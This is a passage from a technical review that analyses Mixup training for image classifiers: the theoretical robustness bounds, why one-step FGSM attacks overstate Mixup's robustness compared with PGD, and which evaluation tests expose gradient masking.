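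Archambault and colleagues argued that keeping the label on a moved picture stops the network from placing class boundaries very close to the training data. Their experiments measured only clean error, which Mixup reduced from 5.5% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.9% to 21.9% on CIFAR-100. They ran no attacks, so their results do not show whether the boundaries moved away from the data in the directions an attacker would use.

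### From the Mixup loss to three penalty terms

Zhang, Deng and colleagues used the same rewriting as the first step of their Lemma 3.1. The lemma is easiest to follow with two classes, labelled y = 0 and y = 1. The network computes a score f(x), predicts class 1 if it is positive, and gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^f(x)) − y f(x).

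After the rewriting, each training picture xᵢ keeps its label yᵢ and moves by a(r − xᵢ), where a = 1 − λ and λ now follows the Beta(α + 1, α) distribution. The lemma then replaces the loss along this path with a second-order Taylor expansion, which uses only the value, slope and curvature at the original picture. Averaging over a and r gives

L_mix = L_std + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + remainder

where L_std is the standard training loss and

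R₁ = (E[a]/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)·(x̄ − xᵢ)

R₂ = (E[a²]/2n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) E_r[(∇f(xᵢ)·(r − xᵢ))²]

R₃ = (E[a²]/2n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) E_r[(r − xᵢ)ᵀ ∇²f(xᵢ) (r − xᵢ)]

Here x̄ is the average training picture. R₁ is the first-order effect of moving each picture towards that average. R₂ penalises steep changes in the score along the lines from one training picture to the others, and R₃ depends on how the score curves along those lines. The lemma holds for any loss of the form h(f(x)) − y f(x) if h and f are twice differentiable.

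The average move E[a] equals α/(2α + 1), which is 1/7 at α = 0.2 and 1/3 at α = 1, and approaches 1/2 as α grows. E[a²] is half of E[a]. The remainder is guaranteed to be negligible only for short moves, and the average move at α = 1 is long, since it covers a third of the distance to another picture.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues therefore checked the approximation by experiment. They trained two models on "two moons", a toy dataset of points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. One model was a logistic regression, and the other was a small two-layer neural network with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The exact and approximate Mixup losses gave similar training curves.

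Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, independently derived a related expansion and tested it on CIFAR-10 with LeNet, a small image classifier. Training on their approximate loss closely reproduced the loss and accuracy of ordinary Mixup, but they had to drop the term containing the second derivatives of f because it made training unstable. This is better evidence than the two-moons test that the expansion describes Mixup on real images, but it covers only a small network and leaves out one of the terms.

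### The upper-bound theorems

To connect Mixup with attacks, Zhang, Deng and colleagues applied the same kind of expansion to the adversarial loss. If an attacker may move a picture by an ℓ2 distance of at most η, the worst loss is approximately

ℓ_adv(η) = ℓ + η |p − y| ‖∇f(x)‖ + (η²/2) p(1 − p) ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ℓ is the loss on the unaltered picture. The worst move follows the gradient of the score, in whichever direction raises the loss.

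Theorem 3.1 covers logistic regression, where f(x) = θ·x and the gradient is the weight vector θ everywhere. Theorem 3.3 extends the result to neural networks with ReLU and max-pooling, an operation that keeps the largest value in each small region. Both theorems state that

L_std + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ_adv(εᵢ√d) for picture i, with εᵢ = Rᵢ · c_x · E[1 − λ]

Here d is the number of pixel values, and c_x is a constant chosen so that every training picture has an ℓ2 length of at least c_x√d. Rᵢ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the picture xᵢ and the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), so it equals 1 if the two are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. It is unrelated to the penalty terms R₁ to R₃. A change of at most ε to each pixel value has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, so εᵢ can also serve as an ℓ∞ budget.

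The theorems assume two classes, the logistic loss and a classifier that labels every training picture correctly. The proofs also assume that the average training picture is zero, which one can arrange by subtracting the average from every picture. For networks, Theorem 3.3 also requires that f(xᵢ) = ∇f(xᵢ)·xᵢ and that the second derivatives of f are zero at the training pictures.

ReLU networks meet this last requirement almost everywhere if they have no biases, which are constants added at each layer. For a given picture, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the network acts as one linear map on nearby pictures. The residual networks common in Mixup experiments have biases, usually in their normalisation layers, so the identity f(x) = ∇f(x)·x need not hold for them.

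The main step of the proof concerns R₁. With the average picture at zero, R₁ becomes

R₁ = (E[a]/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) f(xᵢ)

For a correctly classified picture, yᵢ − pᵢ and f(xᵢ) have the same sign, so each term in the sum is positive and equals |pᵢ − yᵢ| · |f(xᵢ)|. By the definition of the cosine, |f(xᵢ)| equals ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ · ‖xᵢ‖ · Rᵢ. R₁ therefore matches the first-order part of the adversarial loss when η = E[a] · Rᵢ · ‖xᵢ‖, which is at least εᵢ√d. By a similar argument, R₂ is at least as large as the second-order part, and R₃ is zero.

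The proof compares two ways of reducing a picture's score. On average, Mixup at α = 1 moves each picture a third of the way towards the mean picture, which reduces its score by a third. An attacker who follows the gradient can produce the same reduction with a much shorter move, and the theorem's radius is at most the length of that move.

The inequality also holds for a network with standard training if it meets the assumptions. Mixup training makes the left-hand side small, which limits the average adversarial loss over the training pictures. The theorem does not show that this loss is lower than after standard training, and it does not bound robust accuracy on new pictures.

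### The protected radius depends on the margin

Zhang, Deng and colleagues note that the radius depends on the network's weights. Their definitions have a further consequence, which they do not draw. Since ‖xᵢ‖ is at least c_x√d and f(xᵢ) = ∇f(xᵢ)·xᵢ,

εᵢ√d ≤ E[1 − λ] · Rᵢ · ‖xᵢ‖ = E[1 − λ] · |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖

The fraction |f(xᵢ)|/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ is the linearised distance to the decision boundary, meaning the distance at which the score would reach zero if it kept changing at its current rate. The protected radius is therefore at most a third of this distance at α = 1, at most a seventh at α = 0.2, and less than half for every α.

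For a linear classifier, the linearised distance to the decision boundary is the true distance. A change within the protected radius cannot alter the prediction, however the classifier was trained, so the theorem only limits how much the loss can rise while the prediction stays correct. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the score can change as the picture changes, so adversarial examples may exist inside the radius. The theorem would not rule them out, because its approximation uses only the gradient at the original picture.

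The protected radius therefore scales with the network's existing margin, and the theorem does not guarantee protection up to any fixed perturbation budget. To cover the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 at α = 1, every training picture would have to be at a linearised distance of at least 1.5 from the decision boundary. A picture only 0.03 from the boundary has a protected radius of at most 0.01.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues expected the cosines Rᵢ to grow during training because a network that already classifies all its training data correctly can lower the logistic loss further by increasing |f(xᵢ)|, which is the product of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖, ‖xᵢ‖ and Rᵢ. This does not guarantee that Rᵢ grows, since the network could instead increase |f(xᵢ)| through a larger gradient, which would leave the linearised distance unchanged.

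They tested the prediction on 100 artificial data points in ten dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, without weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. The smallest cosine over the 100 points rose from 2.27 × 10⁻⁵ before training to 6.11 × 10⁻² afterwards, and several points had cosines above 0.8. Even after training, the smallest cosine gives a protected radius of only about 2% of that point's length at α = 1.

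The result may not carry over to images, because two random directions are much closer to perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. Their typical cosine is about 1/√d, which is 0.32 in ten dimensions and 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values. If a network's gradient aligned with the image no better than a random direction does, the protected ℓ2 radius at α = 1 would be about 0.08. The matching ℓ∞ budget would be about 0.4 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with the usual test budget of 8. A trained network's gradient may align better, but the ten-dimensional experiment cannot show by how much.

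Theorem 3.2 is meant to remove the dependence on the worst-aligned training point. It assumes that, for some positive threshold τ, a fixed share of possible inputs have a cosine of at least τ with every weight vector that minimises the approximate Mixup loss. Under this assumption and some boundedness conditions, the radius for logistic regression has, with high probability, a positive lower bound that does not depend on the number of training examples. An appendix gives a similar result for networks. The radius therefore need not vanish as the dataset grows, but the constants are unspecified, so the results give no usable perturbation budget for a real classifier.

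### Directions in which the training data hardly vary

Mixup trains a network only on points between training pictures, so R₂ measures the score's slope only along the lines that join them. For a linear classifier with centred data, Lemma 3.3 of Zhang, Deng and colleagues reduces Mixup's effect to a penalty proportional to θᵀΣθ, the variance of the score over the training set, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. An attacker who can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of ε can change the score by ε‖θ‖, which may be large even when the penalty is small.

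(The lemma multiplies θᵀΣθ by the average of (1 − λ)²/λ², which is infinite when α is 1 or less, so the formula can't be taken literally at the usual settings. R₂ has the same data weighting with a finite factor.)

Suppose the data have two uncorrelated features, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The table compares a classifier that gives the second feature a weight of 10 with one that ignores it. Both classify the point x = (1, 0.01) as positive.

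| Quantity | Weights (1, 10) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Data-weighted penalty θᵀΣθ | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Squared length ‖θ‖² | 101 | 1 |
| Score of x | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Distance from x to the boundary | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Largest possible protected radius at α = 1 | 0.036 | 0.33 |
| Score after the worst ℓ2 change of 0.5 | −3.9 | 0.5 |

Removing the second weight lowers the data-weighted penalty by only 1%, so Mixup puts almost no pressure on training to remove it. Yet whether an attack with a budget of 0.5 succeeds depends on this weight. The attacker uses nearly the whole budget to move the second feature by about 50 of its standard deviations. Blends of training points never go that far, because each feature of a blend lies between its values in the two original points.

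The same weakness appears without any approximation. For a linear classifier, the score of a blend is the blend of the two scores, so the exact Mixup loss depends on the weights only through the scores of the training examples. If one pixel is black in every training picture, its weight affects neither the Mixup loss nor the standard loss, however large it is, but an attacker can exploit that weight by brightening the pixel. Theorem 3.1 remains true because the protected radius shrinks as the weight grows.

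In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel vary much less across a dataset than broad areas of light and dark do. If a network relies on those fine patterns, Mixup's penalty does little to reduce that reliance.

The data weighting helps accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also bounded the gap between training loss and loss on new data. The main part of their bound grows with √(rank(Σ)/n), where the rank is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. A plain penalty on ‖θ‖² gives a similar bound, but with the full number of input values in place of the rank. New pictures from the same source also vary little in the directions that Mixup penalises only weakly, so sensitivity there barely reduces accuracy unless someone deliberately changes the picture.

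### A pull towards a linear model

Carratino and colleagues describe the same loss differently. They show that Mixup is equivalent to shrinking all training pictures and labels towards their averages and then adding random noise to both. The noise averages zero, and the noise added to a picture is correlated with the noise added to its label. At α = 1, each picture moves a quarter of the way to the average picture before the noise is added. With ten equally common classes, the label's probability for the correct class falls from 1 to 0.775, and its probability for each wrong class rises from 0 to 0.025.

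Their expansion starts from the shrunken pictures. It has no first-order term, because the noise averages to zero, and its most important penalty has the form

(1/2n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(x̃ᵢ) − J⁽ⁱ⁾‖², weighted by the data covariance

for the squared-error loss. Here x̃ᵢ is a shrunken picture, and J⁽ⁱ⁾ is the gradient of a linear model fitted to the modified data by least squares, with extra weight on example i. Minimising this term draws the network's gradient towards that of a good linear model, whereas a penalty on the gradient's size would draw it towards zero.

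A good linear model can be very sensitive to small changes. If the features are uncorrelated, least squares sets each feature's weight to its covariance with the label divided by its variance. In the example above, a covariance of 0.001 between the second feature and the label would give that feature a weight of 10. The penalty would then favour a weight that an attacker could exploit.

Carratino and colleagues describe Mixup as reducing the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change anywhere. Their penalty is weaker than that description implies because it averages over a finite set of points and gives little weight to low-variance directions.

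With the logistic loss, the penalty is also multiplied by p(1 − p), which falls from 0.19 at 75% confidence to 0.01 at 99%, so the penalty nearly vanishes for very confident predictions. Carratino and colleagues argue that the softened labels prevent this by keeping confidence lower. This may explain why blending pictures without blending their labels works less well.

In one case, Mixup has no effect on the learned model at all. Carratino and colleagues proved that for linear regression with squared error and an intercept, Mixup and standard training have the same solution. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, write the Mixup loss for this case as

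L_mix(w) = (1 − 2c) L_std(w) + 2c (ȳ − w·x̄)²

where c is the average of λ(1 − λ), or 1/6 at α = 1. The last term is zero at the least-squares solution, because the errors there average to zero. The first term is only a rescaled copy of the standard loss, so the solution stays where it was. A least-squares classifier therefore gains no robustness from Mixup against any attack.

Hanselle and colleagues compare this with two other methods on the same problem. Training with Gaussian noise of variance σ² adds the penalty σ²‖β‖², where β contains all the weights except the intercept. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the worst data distribution within a given distance of the real one, adds a penalty proportional to the length of β and the average size of the errors. Both methods penalise the length of β, which determines how much an attacker can change the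 output.

Mixup can still strengthen a penalty that is already present. Hanselle and colleagues show that when Gaussian noise is added after Mixup, the noise penalty is effectively multiplied by 1/(1 − 2c), which is 1.5 at α = 1. The same algebra applies to weight decay, because Mixup shrinks the standard loss but leaves the weight-decay term unchanged. A linear model trained with Mixup can therefore be less sensitive than one trained normally with the same weight-decay setting, but a larger setting would give the standard model the same advantage.

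The result for squared error does not extend to every classifier. Hanselle and colleagues prove that there is a two-class dataset on which Mixup changes the solution of logistic regression, and another on which it changes a least-squares model that is nonlinear in its input. Mixup can therefore alter the kinds of model used in practice, but these examples do not show that the altered model is harder to attack.

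Their framework classes Mixup as training on a single altered data distribution, without searching for a worst case. This agrees with the equivalence that Archambault and colleagues proved, in which every move is random. It also limits what the upper-bound theorems can mean. The average loss over long random moves can exceed the worst loss in a small enough ball, but the ball has to shrink when the network becomes more sensitive in directions that the random moves rarely take.

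### The evidence from attacks

Zhang, Deng and colleagues compared standard training with Mixup under attack in one experiment, on the SVHN house-number pictures. They trained a WideResNet-16-8 network each way and attacked 1,000 random test pictures with FGSM. The Mixup network kept higher accuracy. They drew λ from a lopsided Beta(5, 0.5) distribution, for which the average move in the rewritten loss is about 0.14, so the theorem's radius would be at most about a seventh of the linearised distance to the boundary.

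This experiment again finds that Mixup improves robustness to a one-step attack, but it does not test the theorem. The theorem covers two classes, while SVHN has ten, and the paper does not compute the protected radius for these networks. Measuring |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ on a suitable two-class network would show whether the FGSM perturbations fell within that radius. The experiment also does not include an iterative attack.

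The discussion of Theorem 3.1 restricts the claim to small attacks and describes these as typically single-step. But an attack's size doesn't determine its number of steps, since PGD can take many steps within a very small budget. The theorem bounds the worst loss in the perturbation ball, so it applies to both single-step and multi-step attacks wherever its approximation holds.

The theorem cannot explain why, in the original ImageNet experiment, a Mixup network did better under FGSM but failed almost completely under I-FGSM with the same perturbation limit. One full step along the gradient already maximises the approximate loss, so further steps add nothing. The gap between the two attacks must come from changes in the gradient away from the original image, which the approximation leaves out.

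Zhang, Deng and colleagues left open whether Interpolated Adversarial Training, which combines Mixup with adversarial training, could protect against PGD and other iterative attacks.

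## Why a one-step attack overstates the robustness of Mixup networks

FGSM tests only one point in the ε-ball around an input. A network can classify that point correctly and still make errors elsewhere in the ball, and PGD's smaller steps often find them. Mixup networks are much less accurate under PGD than under FGSM, which shows that the gradient at the original input often does not lead to these errors. It is less certain why Mixup has this effect, because much of the evidence comes from other training methods.

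### How a full step can miss an error

The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so the network is right when the margin is positive. Suppose that, in the direction FGSM picks, the margin follows

m(t) = 1 − 8t + 8t²

where t is the fraction of the budget used. With ε = 8, the values are:

| Change to each pixel | t | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
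| 0 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | correct |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.75 | −0.5 | wrong |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | correct |

The margin's initial slope is −8, so a straight-line estimate puts the margin at −7 after the full step. But the margin stops falling at t = 0.5 and is back at 1 by the end of the step. FGSM tests only that endpoint, so the picture counts as robust, although the network is wrong for every t between about 0.15 and 0.85. An attack that starts from the original picture and takes steps of 2 finds an error at its first step and reaches the lowest margin at its second.

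Running FGSM at several budgets would expose this problem. Here it succeeds at ε = 4 and fails at ε = 8. A true worst-case attack that succeeds at ε = 4 must also succeed at ε = 8, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

Sometimes the errors do not lie on the FGSM path at all. Suppose the margin depends on the changes u and v to two pixels, each as a fraction of the budget:

m(u, v) = 1 − 0.5u − 0.1v + uv

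At the original picture, raising either pixel lowers the margin, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the margin is 1.4. The margin stays positive all the way there, so FGSM would fail at smaller budgets too. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget also raises both pixels first. The gradient for the second pixel then changes sign, so PGD lowers that pixel from then on. Its fifth step reaches (1, −0.75), where the margin is −0.175.

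Overshooting happens in real networks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) studied networks trained on FGSM examples, which can abruptly lose their robustness to PGD during training. Afterwards, a new class boundary appears along the attack direction, and small perturbations fool the network more effectively than large ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plotted the same distortion. FGSM training can produce this shape because it lowers the loss only at the end of a full step. Mixup training uses no such step, so any similar shape in a Mixup network must have another cause.

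### Curvature near the original picture

Both examples depend on the loss being curved, so that its gradient changes over the distance of the attack. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that networks with standard training have high curvature in certain directions, and that 20-step PGD is much more effective against them than FGSM. Adversarial training flattens the loss, so simple attacks on adversarially trained networks do nearly as well as complex ones. A gap between FGSM and PGD is therefore normal for any network without adversarial training.

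Mixup widens the gap between one-step and ten-step attacks. In the original ImageNet experiment, the one-step attack, FGSM, fooled the standard network on 90.7% of pictures and the ten-step attack fooled it on 99.9%, so FGSM missed an available adversarial example for at least 9.2% of pictures. The Mixup network's error rates were 75.2% and 99.6%, so FGSM missed one for at least 24.4%. This is the most direct evidence from a Mixup network that the first gradient became less useful for finding adversarial examples, but it does not show whether FGSM overshot or went in the wrong direction.

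A formula from Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, could help to measure the role of curvature. It estimates the smallest ℓ∞ change that turns class y into class j if the scores z change linearly:

ε_L = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The denominator is the sum, over all pixels, of the absolute differences between the two gradients. In the overshoot example, the formula gives one eighth of the budget, close to the true crossing at 0.15. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, it predicted that no picture would survive a one-step attack at ε = 8, but 13.3% did. For an adversarially trained network, it predicted 55.0% accuracy, and the measured accuracy was 56.2%. All of the standard network's accuracy under FGSM therefore came from departures from linearity. The same comparison on a Mixup network would show how much of its much higher FGSM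 accuracy comes from them too.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues compared the true adversarial loss with their second-order approximation and found that they agreed closely. But they used a logistic regression and a two-layer network, so the result is little evidence about curvature in a deep image classifier.

Other work offers ways to detect gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) plotted the loss around individual pictures and found sharp local curvature in networks trained on adversarial examples, which made one-step attacks produce harmless changes. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared the average loss on FGSM and PGD examples and treated a large difference as a sign of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that in masked networks the loss rises steeply close to the picture and then falls rapidly along the gradient direction,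 much as in the overshoot example. It also found signs of masking in Adversarial Interpolation, a defence that combines interpolation with adversarial examples. Among networks without masking, accuracy under FGSM correlated with accuracy under AutoAttack, so a one-step test can be informative once other tests have ruled out masking.

### Soft labels and low confidence

Mixup also trains on soft labels, which give some probability to more than one class. Label smoothing does this without blending any pictures. With K classes and a smoothing factor s, the correct class gets the probability 1 − s + s/K and every other class gets s/K. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrote the resulting cross-entropy in terms of the gaps Mᵢ between the score of the true class and the scores of the others:

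L = (s/K) Σᵢ Mᵢ + log(1 + Σᵢ e^(−Mᵢ))

The second term alone is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the gaps grow. The first term penalises large gaps. Setting the derivative to zero gives each wrong class a probability of s/K, so every gap settles at

M = log((1 − s + s/K) / (s/K))

With ten classes, the label-smoothed loss is lowest when the correct class's raw score exceeds each of the others by 4.5 at s = 0.1 and by 0.75 at s = 0.9. Fu and colleagues' measurements agree, with raw scores ranging from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, from −0.55 to 4.5 at s = 0.1 and from −0.08 to 0.7 at s = 0.9.

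Dividing all of a network's class scores by a constant shrinks the gaps between them without changing any decision, so smaller gaps alone do not make a network robust. Smaller gradients alone do not stop FGSM, because it uses only their signs. Low confidence even makes vanishing gradients less likely, since they occur when probabilities are near 1. If soft labels mislead FGSM, they must change the gradient's direction or how quickly that direction varies with the input.

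One possible route runs through the cross-entropy gradient, which is

∇L = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes

When one wrong class has most of the probability not assigned to the correct class, the attack mainly pushes the input toward that wrong class. Strong label smoothing makes all the wrong classes almost equally probable, so the gradient becomes an average over many target classes and may not point toward the one that is easiest to reach.

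Mixup softens labels moderately. Carratino and colleagues calculate that Mixup at α = 1 with ten classes gives the same average labels as label smoothing with s = 0.25. The comparison is rough because Mixup also shrinks the pictures and adds correlated noise.

There is some direct evidence that Mixup lowers confidence. Verma and colleagues trained a small network with Mixup on two-dimensional spirals and found regions of low confidence between the classes. On SVHN, Mixup slightly lowered the test error of an 18-layer network, from 2.89% to 2.76%, but raised its average cross-entropy from 0.136 to 0.212, which is consistent with the network being about as accurate but less confident. However, the link from lower confidence to higher FGSM accuracy has only been inferred from work on label smoothing and a related method, logit squeezing.

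### What happened to label smoothing and logit squeezing

Logit squeezing penalises the size of the raw scores, or logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, together with clean logit pairing, which pushes the logits of pairs of unaltered pictures towards each other. Neither method needs adversarial examples. Kannan and colleagues reported that clean logit pairing could compete with adversarial training on two datasets.

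In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained such networks themselves on images with added random noise, and varied PGD's settings. The perturbation budgets were 76.5 for MNIST's handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The table shows accuracies on 1,000 test images.

| Dataset and attack | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
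|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| MNIST, 200 steps of 50, one start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| MNIST, 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps of 2, one start | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 400 steps of 4, one start | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 400 steps of 4, 100 starts | 1.7% | 6.7% |

Mixup's apparent lead over adversarial training under FGSM, a one-step attack, disappears under PGD, which takes many steps. Mosbach and colleagues found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10 for logit squeezing, which looked better than adversarial training under the default attack but worse under the strongest one. They also plotted the loss around test images and saw many local peaks, where an attack that climbs the gradient can get stuck. For some images, PGD found an adversarial example only from a good starting point.

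After this test, *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) still argued that smoothing shrinks the difference between class gradients and so makes networks more robust "at least against gradient-based attack methods". With that qualification, the claim doesn't establish robustness, because a network that only resists gradient-based attacks may still have adversarial examples everywhere.

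Shafahi and colleagues trained networks with label smoothing or logit squeezing and added Gaussian noise to the training images. One CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing had 72.1% accuracy under FGSM and 52.3% under 20-step PGD at ε = 8, compared with 56.2% and 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. PGD with 1,000 steps reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 40.9%. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that their network was then less robust than Mądry and colleagues', but still presented the method as an alternative that takes less computation. Their network kept far more accuracy under PGD than Mosbach and colleagues' did, though Mosbach and colleagues attacked with twice the budget and many more starting points.

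Fu and colleagues then tested label smoothing without added noise on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8 and with very strong smoothing (s = 0.9).

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.1% | 50.7% |
| PGD, margin loss aimed at different classes, 18 restarts | 25.0% | 50.3% |
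| APGD, cross-entropy | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD from deliberately varied starting points, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.1% |
| PGD examples transferred from a standard network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

The smoothed network has almost no robustness, but ordinary 20-step PGD leaves it with an accuracy of nearly 75%. Replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss hardly changed that figure, but changing the targets, step sizes or starting points did. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network, without knowledge of the smoothed network's weights, fooled it on more than 90% of images. Fu and colleagues concluded that smoothing makes gradient attacks settle on poor local solutions, but said they had not found out why.

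These results show that soft labels can create a large false gain, but not that they cause the FGSM gain in Mixup networks. Mixup makes FGSM unreliable but leaves PGD effective, whereas strong label smoothing makes even ordinary PGD unreliable. PGD may remain effective against Mixup networks because Mixup softens labels less. Fu and colleagues found that smoothing had a marked effect on 20-step PGD only at factors above 0.3, slightly more than the 0.25 that corresponds to Mixup at α = 1. A direct test would use both FGSM and PGD to attack networks trained with Mixup, with label smoothing at s = 0.25, and in the standard way.

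Soft labels can also add to masking that has another cause. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately built a masked network by combining label smoothing with one-step adversarial training from larger random starting points, and obtained inflated robust accuracy. Soft labels also don't always help against PGD. In Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST tests, label smoothing without noise gave 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD at every strength they tried.

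### Smoothing only along lines between pictures

Mixup smooths the network only along the lines between training pictures, which could also explain its failures under attack. Verma and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not measure how steeply the network's scores change away from those lines.

Limited smoothing explains why PGD still finds adversarial examples, but not why FGSM misses them. If the scores are steep in a direction that training did not smooth, the gradient at the original input already points that way, and a one-step attack can follow it. FGSM fails only if the gradient also changes along the step, so a full explanation must include curvature.

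Shafahi and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian noise bear on this idea because the noise moves pictures in all directions. They argued that more noise carries the effect of soft labels further from the training pictures and so helps against multi-step attacks. For a label-smoothed CIFAR-10 network, raising the noise level from 20 to 30 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.0% to 53.9% but lowered accuracy under FGSM from 75.3% to 64.8%. When PGD used a margin loss, however, accuracy was 41.3% at the lower noise level and 40.7% at the higher one, so the apparent gain from more noise depended on the choice of loss.

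### Five warning signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest gradient masking, and warn that the list may not cover every case. The table compares these behaviours with results for Mixup, from the original ImageNet experiment and Verma and colleagues' unbounded attack, and for Fu and colleagues' smoothed network.

| Warning sign | Mixup | Label smoothing, s = 0.9 |
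|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than repeated ones | No: 75.2% error under FGSM, 99.6% after ten steps | Yes: 67.2% accuracy under FGSM, 74.8% under PGD |
| Attacks without access to the network do better than white-box ones | No: 40.9% error for transferred I-FGSM, 99.6% for white-box | Yes: 8.2% accuracy under transferred PGD, 74.8% under white-box |
| Unbounded attacks do not always succeed | Barely: 1% accuracy remains | Not reported |
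| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Not reported | Not reported |
| A larger budget does not increase success | Not reported | Not reported |

Mixup networks show neither of the first two signs, so nothing here suggests that the masking affects PGD as well as FGSM. The last sign would be the most useful to check, because FGSM shows that behaviour in the overshoot example.

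Under FGSM, Verma and colleagues' Mixup network was about 15 points more accurate than a network trained with PGD. Adversarial training works directly on the worst case and Mixup does not, so Mixup should not easily beat it. Such a large lead under a weak attack is a reason to try a stronger one. Logit squeezing and label smoothing had similar leads, which disappeared under stronger attacks.

*Region Mixup* (2024), which tests a variant of Mixup that mixes parts of images, reports white-box results only under FGSM. The stated reason is that PGD is strong enough to make any observed gains less relevant in practice. But a gain that disappears under PGD at the same perturbation budget was not a real gain in robustness. The paper cites the original Mixup study as precedent for using FGSM, but that study also reported results under a ten-step attack.

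### What the unbounded attack can show

Verma and colleagues' unbounded PGD attack reduced accuracy almost to zero. This shows only that the gradients are not missing or useless everywhere. On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, four of the attack's 200 steps are enough to exceed a budget of 8/255, and 100 can move a pixel across its whole range.

The overshoot example would pass this check. An unbounded attack with small steps succeeds before it has used a quarter of the budget, so accuracy falls to zero, yet the picture still counts as robust under FGSM. Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed network also passed. The unbounded attack reduced its accuracy to 0.00%, but increasing bounded PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by another 11 points. The relevant check for a claim about FGSM is a bounded repeated attack at the same ε, and Verma and colleagues found no significant gain in their own PGD test.

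They had also suggested that mixing might force an attacker to search more directions and use more computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that this extra computation does not make a network more robust, even if adversarial examples take ten seconds to find instead of one.

### What a sufficient test contains

The failures above show which tests a new mixing method should pass before anyone believes a high robust accuracy.

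- **Several step sizes and numbers of steps.** With one start in each case, larger and more numerous steps took logit squeezing on MNIST from 70.6% to 39.0%. The number of steps should rise until accuracy stops falling.
- **Many starting points.** Restarts took the same network from 39.0% to 5.0%. Deliberately varied starts were the most effective white-box attack on label smoothing.
- **A margin loss, aimed at several wrong classes.** For one of Shafahi and colleagues' smoothed networks, a margin loss reduced accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.9% to 40.7%. Even on a well-made adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 44.1% under APGD with cross-entropy and 38.8% with the targeted DLR loss. Fu and colleagues' results show that a change of loss is not enough without restarts or other targets.
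- **A gradient-free attack and a transfer attack.** Both can find adversarial examples when the network's own gradients mislead. A single gradient-free run can also be too weak: Mosbach and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates gradients from loss values at random nearby points, and it left logit squeezing on MNIST with an accuracy of 54.1%.
- **Several budgets.** Accuracy that rises with the budget means that the attack is failing.

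Evaluators should run the same attacks on an adversarially trained network for comparison. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained network's accuracy stayed between 49% and 52% under every white-box variant of PGD, while the smoothed network's ranged from 0.15% to almost 75%. Athalye and colleagues also recommend combining attacks picture by picture. If two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the test set, its accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% when the two are combined.

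Ten steps of I-FGSM defeat plain Mixup almost completely at the perturbation budget of the original ImageNet experiment, so the full set of tests is unnecessary there. The full set matters for methods that keep substantial accuracy under ordinary PGD, as strong label smoothing did.

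## Mixup at prediction time and its failure under adaptive attack

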